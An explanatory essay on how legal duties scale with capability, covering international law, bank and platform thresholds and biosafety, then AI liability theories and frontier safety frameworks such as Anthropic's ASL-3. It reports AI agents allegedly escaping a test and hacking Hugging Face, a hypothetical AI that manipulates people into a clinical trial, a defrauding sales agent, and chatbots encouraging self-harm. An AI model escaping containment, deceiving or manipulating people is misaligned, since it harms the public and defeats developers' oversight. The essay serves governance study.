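Between states, a duty to prevent harm is usually one of due diligence. A state must make its best efforts, judged partly by its means. The leading example is the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), which Bosnia brought against Serbia. Bosnian Serb forces had killed over 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men after taking the town of Srebrenica in July 1995. The court found that this was genocide but lacked enough evidence that the killers had acted under Serbian direction or control. It still held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide because, according to *International Court Rules That Serbia is Not Responsible for Genocide* (Dworkin, 2007), Serbian authorities had failed to use their influence.

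How much a state must do to prevent genocide depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit it. The International Court of Justice judged this capacity by the state's distance from the events and the strength of its political and other links with those people. Serbia had been giving the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support, and the court found that withdrawing it would have greatly constrained their options. A rich state on another continent might have had a larger army but far less influence. Serbia's duty began once it knew, or should have known, of a serious risk. A state could not escape responsibility by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded.

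The court awarded Bosnia no compensation because Bosnia could not show that Serbian efforts would have prevented the massacre. It only declared that Serbia had broken the law. A duty based on influence can easily lead to such a weak remedy. Influence seldom amounts to control, so a court can be confident that a state should have tried and still not know what trying would have achieved.

Climate law refers to capability explicitly. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, states have "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". All of them must help, but those that have contributed more to the problem or can do more about it should take the lead. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 divided countries into two groups, setting binding emission limits for a list of industrialised countries and none for the rest. The list was soon out of date, because within about ten years China,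 which was not on it, had become the largest emitter. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target, which is supposed to reflect its highest possible ambition in the light of its circumstances. This lets duties vary more gradually with capability, but makes it harder to tell when a country has fallen short.

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice unanimously advised that states have binding duties to protect the climate (American Society of International Law). Parties to the Paris Agreement must act with due diligence, taking measures in line with their differing responsibilities and capabilities. *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* (Foster, 2025) describes this as a duty for states to do their utmost to limit climate change. The court thus gave legal force to a standard that varies from state to state. A year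 earlier, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had advised that states with greater means must do more to cut emissions, but that poorer states may not use their lack of means as an excuse for undue delay.

### Stronger and weaker armies

The law of war starts from the principle that both sides have the same obligations. But a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take all "feasible" precautions to spare civilians, which many governments understand to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances. An army that can watch a building by drone for a day before hitting it with a guided bomb can do more than a militia with unguided rockets, so the same rule requires more of it. Neither may target civilians. The army does not have to buy the drone, however, so the rule gives it some incentive to avoid acquiring capabilities that would add to its duties.

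In *On a Differential Law of War* (2011), the Harvard legal scholar Gabriella Blum considers whether the law should go further and openly require more of the stronger side, as climate and trade agreements do of richer countries. A powerful army can usually do more damage, and it can often accept extra risk or expense to protect civilians without losing the war. Weaker forces may ignore rules they cannot follow without being defeated, so holding both sides to the same rules might protect fewer people.

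One objection is that a civilian has the same claim to protection whoever is attacking. Fighters who know that their enemy must hold back also have a reason to hide among civilians, and soldiers may respect the rules less if the other side has easier ones. Strength is also hard to measure, since a superpower's patrol can be the weaker side in a particular valley. The civilian's equal claim seems a decisive reason not to relax the weaker side's duties, but it is no reason not to raise the stronger side's. Raising them could still encourage fighters to hide among civilians, and the extra precautions might save more people than the hiding endangered in some wars but not in others.

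### Banks and the $250 billion line

Bank regulation in the United States uses dollar thresholds. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets, on the theory that the failure of a large bank can bring down others. The rules covered matters such as capital, cash reserves and stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession. Regional banks objected that they were paying for precautions designed for Wall Street. In 2015, Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, was among those who asked Congress to raise the threshold.

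In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank rules to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which of those rules to keep for banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion. The following year, the Fed sorted large banks into four categories and applied the lightest requirements to most banks in that range.

Under the 2018 line, Silicon Valley Bank was too small to need the full set of rules for banks whose failure might threaten the whole financial system. It had $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 and about $211 billion two years later. Most of its customers were technology start-ups and their investors. Over 94 per cent of its deposits by value were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March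 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on a sale of securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed it. On 12 March the government guaranteed all of its deposits, using an exception meant for failures that threaten the whole financial system.

The Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct in April 2023, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. Barr first blamed the bank's managers for failing to manage basic risks. He also found that supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not acted forcefully on the problems they found. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Barr also blamed the looser rules that followed the 2018 law and a change in supervisory policy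 that made staff less assertive.

Barr's team estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022, and about 17 per cent short in February 2023. Those shortfalls would have been a warning, and would probably have led to an order to fix them. The review did not conclude that tougher rules would have prevented the failure. The stress tests might not have helped much, since the Fed's main scenario for 2022 kept interest rates low, and the bank's problem was rising rates.

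The line's position therefore explains only part of what happened. The bank's supervisors already had the authority to act on 31 findings and were too slow to use it. The choice of total assets as the measure also mattered, because it gave little indication of what made the bank fragile, which was how quickly it had grown and how many of its depositors would flee. Signature Bank and First Republic, both also below $250 billion, failed within two months. Three failures do not establish that the old line was right, because many banks of similar size survived under the same rules, and all of them would have had to pay for stricter ones.

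A threshold can also be in the right place but take effect too late for something that grows faster than the supervisors' timetable. The bank had tripled in size in two years. It moved into the Fed's programme for large banks in 2021, received its first ratings under it in August 2022, and would not have had its first stress test until 2024.

### Forty-five million users

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Smaller platforms have basic duties, such as giving people a way to report illegal content, and the smallest firms are exempt from many of them. A company above that threshold must assess each year how its service might spread illegal content, harm children or distort elections. It must then reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and give approved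 researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

Platforms publish their own user numbers every six months, and the extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company that it has reached the threshold. The duties end if the company stays below 45 million users for a full year. Even a simple count can lead to litigation. The fashion retailer Zalando argued that only about 31 million of its users should count, because the rest were not buying from the outside sellers that make it a platform. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in September 2025. Because Zalando could not tell which of its 83 million users had seen those sellers' listings, the Commission could count them all.

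The number of users is a reasonable guide to how many people a badly run platform could affect, but not to how badly it would affect each of them. The user threshold covers an online shop that sells shoes to half of Europe but is far too high to cover a forum where 5,000 people encourage one another to commit violence.

### Biosafety levels

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for organisms that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and needs little more than a sink, a closed door and careful working habits. Level 2 covers agents such as salmonella. At level 3, for dangerous agents that spread through the air, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, air must flow into the laboratory from the corridor. Level 4 is for agents such as the Ebola virus. Scientists there work in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply.

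The required biosafety level depends on the agent and the planned work. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American guidance allowed routine testing of patients' samples at level 2 but required level 3 for growing the virus. Growing large volumes of an organism can also require extra precautions. The number of people a laboratory employs is irrelevant. Three people who want to grow the tuberculosis bacterium need level 3, however small their budget, while a university with thousands of scientists can study harmless yeast at level 1.

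This system works only if people know what they are handling. In 2004, researchers in Beijing used a procedure that was supposed to kill the SARS virus, then moved the material to an ordinary laboratory. The procedure had not worked, and colleagues caught SARS while following the rules for dead virus rather than those for live virus, which were strict enough. The outbreak infected nine people and killed one.

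### Which capability each rule counts

These regimes use "capability" in all the senses that people tend to confuse, and some use a proxy for it that is easier to count.

| Rule | What makes the duty stricter | Sense of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | A more probable or larger loss, or a cheaper precaution | How much harm could follow |
| Superior-skill rule | The defendant's own knowledge and skill | What the actor knows and can do |
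| *The T.J. Hooper* | Protective devices that the trade could readily buy | What the actor could do |
| Abnormally dangerous activities | Danger that remains after reasonable care | How much harm could follow |
| Duty to prevent genocide | Influence over the likely perpetrators | What the actor can do |
| Climate duties | Means, and past contribution to the problem | What the actor can do, together with causation |
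| Feasible precautions in war | Available weapons and intelligence | What the actor can do |
| US bank supervision | Total assets | How much harm could follow, estimated by size |
| Digital Services Act | Monthly users in the EU | How much harm could follow, estimated by reach |
| Biosafety levels | The agent and the procedure | What the thing can do |

The rules based on the actor's own abilities are mostly sliding standards, probably because nobody has found a good unit for skill or influence. The biosafety levels are the only rules in the table that grade the dangerous thing itself, as a capability threshold for AI models would. This grading is possible because most of the listed agents have already made people ill, and doctors have recorded how they spread and how many patients died.

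## The view that liability should set the developer's duty

Nobody has a comparable record for AI models. New ones come out every few months, and the worst feared harms have not happened, so anyone who grades models in advance has to rely on tests and predictions. A court can avoid this difficulty because it waits until someone is hurt, then asks whether the developer took enough care given what it knew, or should have known, about that model.

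In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of this approach for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. He thinks negligence should be the main basis for lawsuits by injured people against the companies that train and release these models. Because the models do so many things and change so fast, he expects a general duty of reasonable care to fit them better than a specialised rule would.

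### Negligence from training to release

Negligence is the only form of liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. If a model wrote a worm that wrecked someone's computer, that person could therefore sue the developer, even if they had never used the model. A developer can also be negligent in how it protects a model's weights from theft, in publishing them, or in running the model inside the company before release. Product liability law may not cover these cases, because it mainly concerns goods sold or distributed to others.

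The duty is much narrower when the harm is neither physical injury nor property damage. Suppose a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer. Negligence law seldom compensates people who have lost only money, and the customer can't sue the agent for fraud because it isn't a person. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty to require developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

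Whether a developer has breached its duty depends on how dangerous the release is, so the duty grows with the model's capability. Ramakrishnan compares three models, one that can carry out a long cyberattack by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find them only in simple code. Releasing the first requires the most caution and the strongest justification because it is the most likely to cause serious harm. A court need not decide at what point a model becomes "dangerous". It can also consider what other tools exist. Once many attackers have strong hacking models, publishing another may help defenders more than attackers, so a release that would once have been careless may become reasonable.

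Liability for misuse by other people is harder to settle. An AI tutor might teach a beginner to code well enough to steal from a crypto wallet. Ramakrishnan thinks the developer should not have to pay merely because its model made the theft possible. But he also rejects what he says is the view of some people in the industry, that developers should never pay for misuse. He would let judges dismiss weak claims early, so that the fear of being sued does not keep useful models off the market.

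A developer's liability for misuse depends largely on whether it could have foreseen that misuse. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts increasingly hold that a third party's act ends the defendant's responsibility only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies would struggle to argue that cyberattacks were unforeseeable, since they warn of them in their own publications. A safety framework that names a threat is evidence that the company foresaw it. Even so, some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. States have disagreed about whether gun manufacturers should be liable, and they may well disagree about AI developers too.

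### Judging the builders

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, objects to rules that focus on the technology rather than the people who make it, such as the EU's AI Act with its compute threshold. He argues that this focus lets engineers dissociate themselves from the harm they cause, whereas under negligence law their liability would depend on how carefully they designed, tested and maintained the system.

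A jury could do this without understanding how billions of weights produce an answer. Ramakrishnan points out that courts judge human error without first working out the neuroscience behind it. Jurors could look at test results, internal warnings and the decision to release the model. A developer could not easily escape liability by arguing that its model behaved unpredictably. In Choi's view, releasing a volatile system without proper controls would itself be careless, and the developer need only have been able to foresee the general kind of harm.

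Choi would expect even an unpaid hobbyist to know what any reasonably prudent AI modeller knows, but would not expect anyone to use research that is not yet well established in practice. A leading laboratory might have to do more under the superior-skill rule, because it may have discovered dangers and safeguards that nobody else knows about.

### Paying for harm whatever the care

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil thinks negligence law would let developers off too easily. He would make them strictly liable, like people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. If he ran someone over in his SUV, he writes, a court would consider whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to be just as narrow with AI, checking whether a developer ran the standard tests but not whether it should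 have deployed the model at all. Yet the best current practices may not make a model safe, and a developer that had to pay for the harm even if it followed them would have a reason to wait for better ones.

Ramakrishnan disputes this reading of the law. He cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could likewise decide that a developer breached its duty by releasing an AI model, though it might be reluctant to if millions of people found the model useful.

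His own objection to strict liability is that much of a model's benefit goes to people other than its developer. Suppose a company is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask want to take the medicine safely, but a few may use the answer to harm themselves. If the company must pay for every such injury and earns very little from each person it helps, it will make the model refuse too often. Weil proposes subsidising AI work that benefits others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would give the company no more reason to answer that question.

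Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities would avoid much of this problem, but courts would then have to decide which capabilities qualify, a decision that liability was supposed to make unnecessary. American law also exempts common activities, a rule Shavell criticises, so the liability might no longer apply once enough companies had such models.

Some harms are too large for any company to pay for, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Weil would therefore add punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, fails to recruit enough people honestly and manipulates others into taking part. If some of them suffered terrible side effects, a court could make the company compensate them. But the same tendency to deceive might have led to a far larger disaster in a system that hid it for longer, and Weil would make the company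 pay for that larger risk too.

This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose the most a company could insure against is $10 billion. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could account for a loss of up to $10 trillion. With only ten, the limit would be $100 billion. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with new drugs.

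### A $5 billion firm and a $200 billion disaster

Ramakrishnan gives figures for a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety regimes, and it can never lose more than it owns. The table uses his figures to calculate each regime's expected cost to society and to the developer under strict liability.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected damage | Cost plus the firm's expected payment |
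|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The firm does best with the basic regime, even though the comprehensive one is best for society. Switching to the comprehensive regime would cost the firm another $190 million and prevent $1.8 billion of expected damage, but it would reduce the firm's expected payment by only $45 million.

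Negligence can do better, because a firm that takes enough care pays no damages. If courts accepted the advanced regime as reasonable care, the firm would choose it, since it costs $50 million and the firm expects to lose $60 million with the basic regime. But under the Hand formula, reasonable care requires the comprehensive regime, because moving from advanced to comprehensive costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected damage. A firm that expected courts to apply the formula correctly would choose the basic regime, since its expected loss of $60 million is less than the $200 million cost of full compliance.

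Ramakrishnan writes that negligence would give this firm a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger regimes, but by his figures the incentive is large enough only for the advanced one. The comprehensive regime would be worth its cost only to a firm with assets of more than $30 billion under negligence, or $37.5 billion under strict liability. These calculations leave out punitive damages and reputational harm, either of which could change the firm's choice.

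In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible firm cannot. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula might estimate from its compute and AI revenue. In the example, the rivals would be liable for $195 billion. They would expect to pay $1.95 billion if the firm chose the basic regime, and about $1.76 billion less if it chose the comprehensive one. The rivals would therefore gain from the comprehensive regime even if they paid the extra $190 million themselves.

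Friedman hopes that firms would monitor one another and share safety tools. But the firm's own calculation stays the same, so the scheme works only if its rivals can find out what it is doing and influence it. The scheme also makes careful companies pay for a careless one. And the damage from some disasters could exceed even the companies' combined assets. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

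### A bill that treats models as products

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a model bill for American states, written by Alex Tsalidis. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would legally treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. A victim could collect the full damages from any liable company in the chain from developer to deployer, and that company could then recover part of the money from the others.

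The bill combines a threshold with a sliding standard, much as Wyoming did for truck drivers. A company is a frontier developer if it controls a frontier model or has used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run, a figure that each state could change. A frontier model must be able to work across at least two kinds of mental task and be capable of causing serious harm, such as death, if it ran without human control. Courts would consider whether a developer's precautions were "commensurate with the model's capabilities and foreseeable risks", since the bill does not list a fixed set of safeguards for every frontier model.

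Tsalidis also tries to make cases easier to prove. Developers would have to keep test results and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could draw an unfavourable conclusion from missing records. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously. Following regulations or industry practice would not be enough by itself to avoid liability.

### The suits against OpenAI

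California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards for such experiments and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times and had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

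These allegations assume that a developer's duty to contain a model grows with the model's ability to hack. OpenAI's spokesman responded that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, as the Associated Press reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). That response may help the company argue that it was no more careless than its rivals, but it also makes the problem look more foreseeable.

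However, California is suing under its law against unfair business practices and for public nuisance, or interference with rights that a community shares, rather than for negligence. It is asking the court to order changes, take away profits from the alleged violations and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of OpenAI's two named entities, the penalties would total $400,000, so the orders would probably matter much more. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true, whether unsafe testing is a public nuisance, or how secure a test must be for models like these.

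Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT. It alleges that OpenAI knew of serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. That is a stronger accusation than failing to foresee the risks. At least eight other states are also suing, and the Associated Press reports that they accuse OpenAI of hurting children, giving dangerous medical advice, and encouraging paranoia, self-harm and violence. OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. No court has settled whether those protections were adequate. Even a fairly weak chatbot can encourage someone's delusions, so these cases may do more to clarify the basic duty of care than how it should rise with capability.

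### Proof, custom and delay

A victim who sues for negligence has to show what the developer did wrong, but the developer holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan would ease this burden with a "behavioural malfunction doctrine". If a model did something clearly unacceptable, such as stealing, the jury could infer carelessness without further evidence. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

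Causation is a harder problem to solve. A victim must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, not just that its model did. If the company skipped a test, for instance, he must show that running it would have led the company to fix the model or withhold it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some victims, such as people whose bank passwords are stolen, will never learn that AI was involved. Proof is even harder when the weights are published, because the developer has no log of what people do with the copies. Ramakrishnan observes that a developer worried about lawsuits therefore has some reason to publish the weights, even where that is riskier. The record-keeping rules in the model bill would not help much if a hacker ran a copy at home.

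Negligence might also set too low a standard if the whole industry is careless. *The T.J. Hooper* partly addresses this by letting courts reject an industry's custom. But Choi suggests that AI developers might be better judged by the standard for doctors and lawyers, who usually meet their duty by following an established practice even if other experts disagree with it. He thinks this would leave room for different methods while the field is unsettled, and courts could still punish obviously unacceptable conduct. This seems risky, because a small group of competing companies would largely set the custom by which courts judged them.

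Court cases can also take years, and most end in settlements that set no precedent. In 2025, a federal judge let a mother proceed with a suit against Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense bond with a chatbot. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any verdict on what care they owed. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) adds that judges may lack the expertise to set good rules, and that varying state laws would especially burden small developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues reply that the threat of a long lawsuit can change a company's behaviour well before judgment. Courts can also respond to a new danger without waiting for a regulator to update its rules, and the industry may find many courts harder to influence than one agency.

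Ramakrishnan worries more that liability could discourage testing. If a company looks for dangers and finds them, plaintiffs can use the results to show that it knew, which may lead to punitive damages. The company may therefore prefer not to look, even though everyone else depends on it to find out what its models can do. Strict liability would not solve this, since evidence that a model can cause harm would still help plaintiffs.

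Weil considers liability the best tool for most AI policy problems, but accepts that it will not produce enough safety research or deal with harms such as election interference. Ramakrishnan wants regulators or neutral experts to have the power to make developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt. He and his co-authors would probably choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one, but they would keep both. Breaking a safety rule is strong evidence of negligence, so lawsuits give companies another reason to obey regulators. Because courts don't usually treat obeying the rules as a complete defence, a developer that knows of a danger the regulator has missed still has to act on it.

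## The view that measured capabilities should trigger safeguards

Courts usually judge whether a developer was careful enough only after someone is hurt. AI companies use safety frameworks to try to decide in advance what precautions they should take. Anthropic describes the promises in its framework as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". For instance, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must stop novices from getting that help.

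METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### Why make safeguards conditional

Advocates of if-then commitments, including METR and Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, hope the commitments will lead developers to take precautions when the danger arises, and spare them the expense for weaker models. They also hope that people who disagree about how fast AI will improve can agree on what to do at each level of capability.

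People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can still agree to require safeguards once a model has it. Suppose two managers, Asha and Ben, disagree about when models will be able to help novices make biological weapons. Asha expects it next year and Ben in fifteen years. Good safeguards cost $40 million a year. If the company has to run them from today, Ben thinks it will waste $600 million. If it has to run them only once a model has the capability, Ben expects the company to spend nothing on them for fifteen years, while Asha expects them to be in place next year.

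They still have to agree on what counts as helping a novice and how strong the safeguards must be. If the safeguards take a year to build, they will also disagree about timing again, because Asha will want to start now and Ben will think it is too early. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses this by having the company start work on safeguards once a system seems likely to cross a threshold, even if the company has not formally decided that the system has crossed it.

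A conditional rule can also set a deadline for building safeguards. If a company cannot release a model without a working filter, the people who want to release it have a reason to help build one. Anthropic considers this incentive one of the successes of its policy. A company that writes the rule early can also decide what is safe enough before a launch date depends on that decision.

A company that commits to adding safeguards when its models reach a certain capability can still revise that commitment later. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky notes that Anthropic was always able to revise its policy, although it was easy to get the impression that it could not. Such an if-then commitment is a public plan, and the main consequence for a company that breaks it is damage to its reputation.

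### From a threat to a published decision

A framework starts with a threat model, an account of how a particular harm could come about. OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm that existing tools do not already make possible, and that would be immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability, and this requirement can exclude a grave danger. In 2025 the company moved nuclear weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because nobody can fully study their development without access to classified information.

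The company then chooses the threshold. According to METR, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then looks for the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it.

OpenAI next runs automated capability evaluations on every model the framework covers, and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a threshold has been reached. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because an attacker might get around the refusals. If the results are unclear, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a review by outside experts. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since people may later find ways to get more out of it.

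If the model has crossed a threshold, the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI lists the ways the harm could happen, matches each with a safeguard, and decides how to measure whether the safeguard works. For malicious users, it might show that the model reliably refuses to help them, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. A model with a weak filter could therefore be acceptable to release to twenty vetted laboratories but not to the public.

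OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he appoints decides. OpenAI then publishes a summary of the tests, its reasons for releasing the model and, if the model is above the High threshold, its safeguards. It can leave out details to protect trade secrets or safety.

### How Anthropic activated ASL-3

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, used AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories. More capable models needed higher levels of protection. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic has since dropped that general promise. At first an ASL could describe either a model or its safeguards, but from October 2024 it meant only a set of safeguards.

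ASL-3 was the first step above the protections Anthropic used for its early models. One of its triggers was much like the present CB-1 threshold, which concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds, but it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The main concern in the threat model was that few people have the skill to make such a weapon, but a model on public sale could offer help to millions.

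Before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and compared its answers on a public set of biology questions. It concluded that the model did not need ASL-3. Tests of Claude Opus 4 that spring did not establish that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could no longer rule this out. It released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

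The precaution followed from Anthropic's policy, which since October 2024 had required a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. If the evidence left a 30 per cent chance that a model had crossed it, a company that required proof of safety would add stronger safeguards, while one that waited for proof of danger would release the model with its ordinary ones. Requiring proof of safety makes sense when the safeguards' burden is small compared with the possible harm, though they will block some legitimate biologists' questions.

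The protections for users included classifiers, separate models that check prompts and answers and block dangerous ones as they appear. Trusted customers could apply for exemptions. Anthropic also paid people to report jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, and looked for signs of new ones. Other ASL-3 measures protected the weights from theft. Plans Anthropic published in October 2024 included requiring several people to authorise access, giving staff access only for limited periods and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

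Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The earlier version had excluded only insiders working for a sophisticated state from the threats it covered, and the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the threat came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of a few employees. That argument is reasonable for this threat, since a single reliable jailbreak could spread to thousands of users. But Anthropic changed the standard just before it had to meet it, and no outside body had to approve the change.

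Anthropic had the safeguards ready, so it could take the precaution without holding back the model. The case is good evidence that a threshold can make a company prepare in advance and act before it is certain, but much weaker evidence of what a company will do when its safeguards are not ready.

### Three frameworks compared

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in how firmly they tie safeguards to thresholds. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, and version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025. It uses version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from 2025, to which the company added another kind of capability level in April 2026.

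| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| Threshold for help with weapons | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known threats | Gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" |
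| Main evidence | A report on all the company's main models every three to six months | Test results and a report on safeguards for each covered release | Evaluations and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person he appoints | Internal governance body |
| If safeguards are not ready | Delay in certain situations that depend on rivals | No release at High, no further development at Critical | Conditions for stopping release or development |

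The three weapons thresholds are worded similarly but require different judgements. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly consider how much the model helps one person or group. Google DeepMind also considers whether the help would add to "expected harm at severe scale", which also depends on how many people would try and how much damage they would do. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. If ten novices try and each success kills 10,000 people, the model adds 2,000 expected deaths. If only one tries, it adds 200. Under the other two policies, an evaluator could judge the change in the novice's chances without estimating how many people would try.

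OpenAI measures how much a model helps people beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares that help with a world without generative AI. These fixed baselines stop the threshold from drifting upward. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the best one already on sale, a series of small improvements could add up to a very dangerous model without any one of them looking significant.

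OpenAI considers other companies when it chooses its safeguards. If a rival released a model above the same threshold without comparable protections, OpenAI could relax its own. It would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Companies call this reasoning marginal risk analysis, because it considers only the risk that a model adds to existing risk.

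At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve each risk report and any decisions that follow from it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve the report. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group cannot block a decision, and the company's leaders can act without consulting it, but the board can reverse what they decide.

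These arrangements give most of the power to people who also answer for the company's commercial success. Anthropic has added some checks. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, and it shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees. An outside expert must review a report if it covers a model above the automated-research threshold and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewer publishes any disagreements but cannot stop a release.

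The other companies' policies vary more. METR found that all twelve policies described safeguards for deployment, but only nine used capability thresholds. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Amazon's and xAI's policies covered only halting deployment, so a company following either could in principle keep training a model it had judged too dangerous to release.

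### Anthropic's two columns

For each of four thresholds, Anthropic's current policy lists what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic does not promise to take the second set of measures on its own, because it thinks a careful company that paused while others continued might leave the world less safe.

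At the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's own commitment is close to its industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and expects but does not guarantee that these will satisfy the recommendation.

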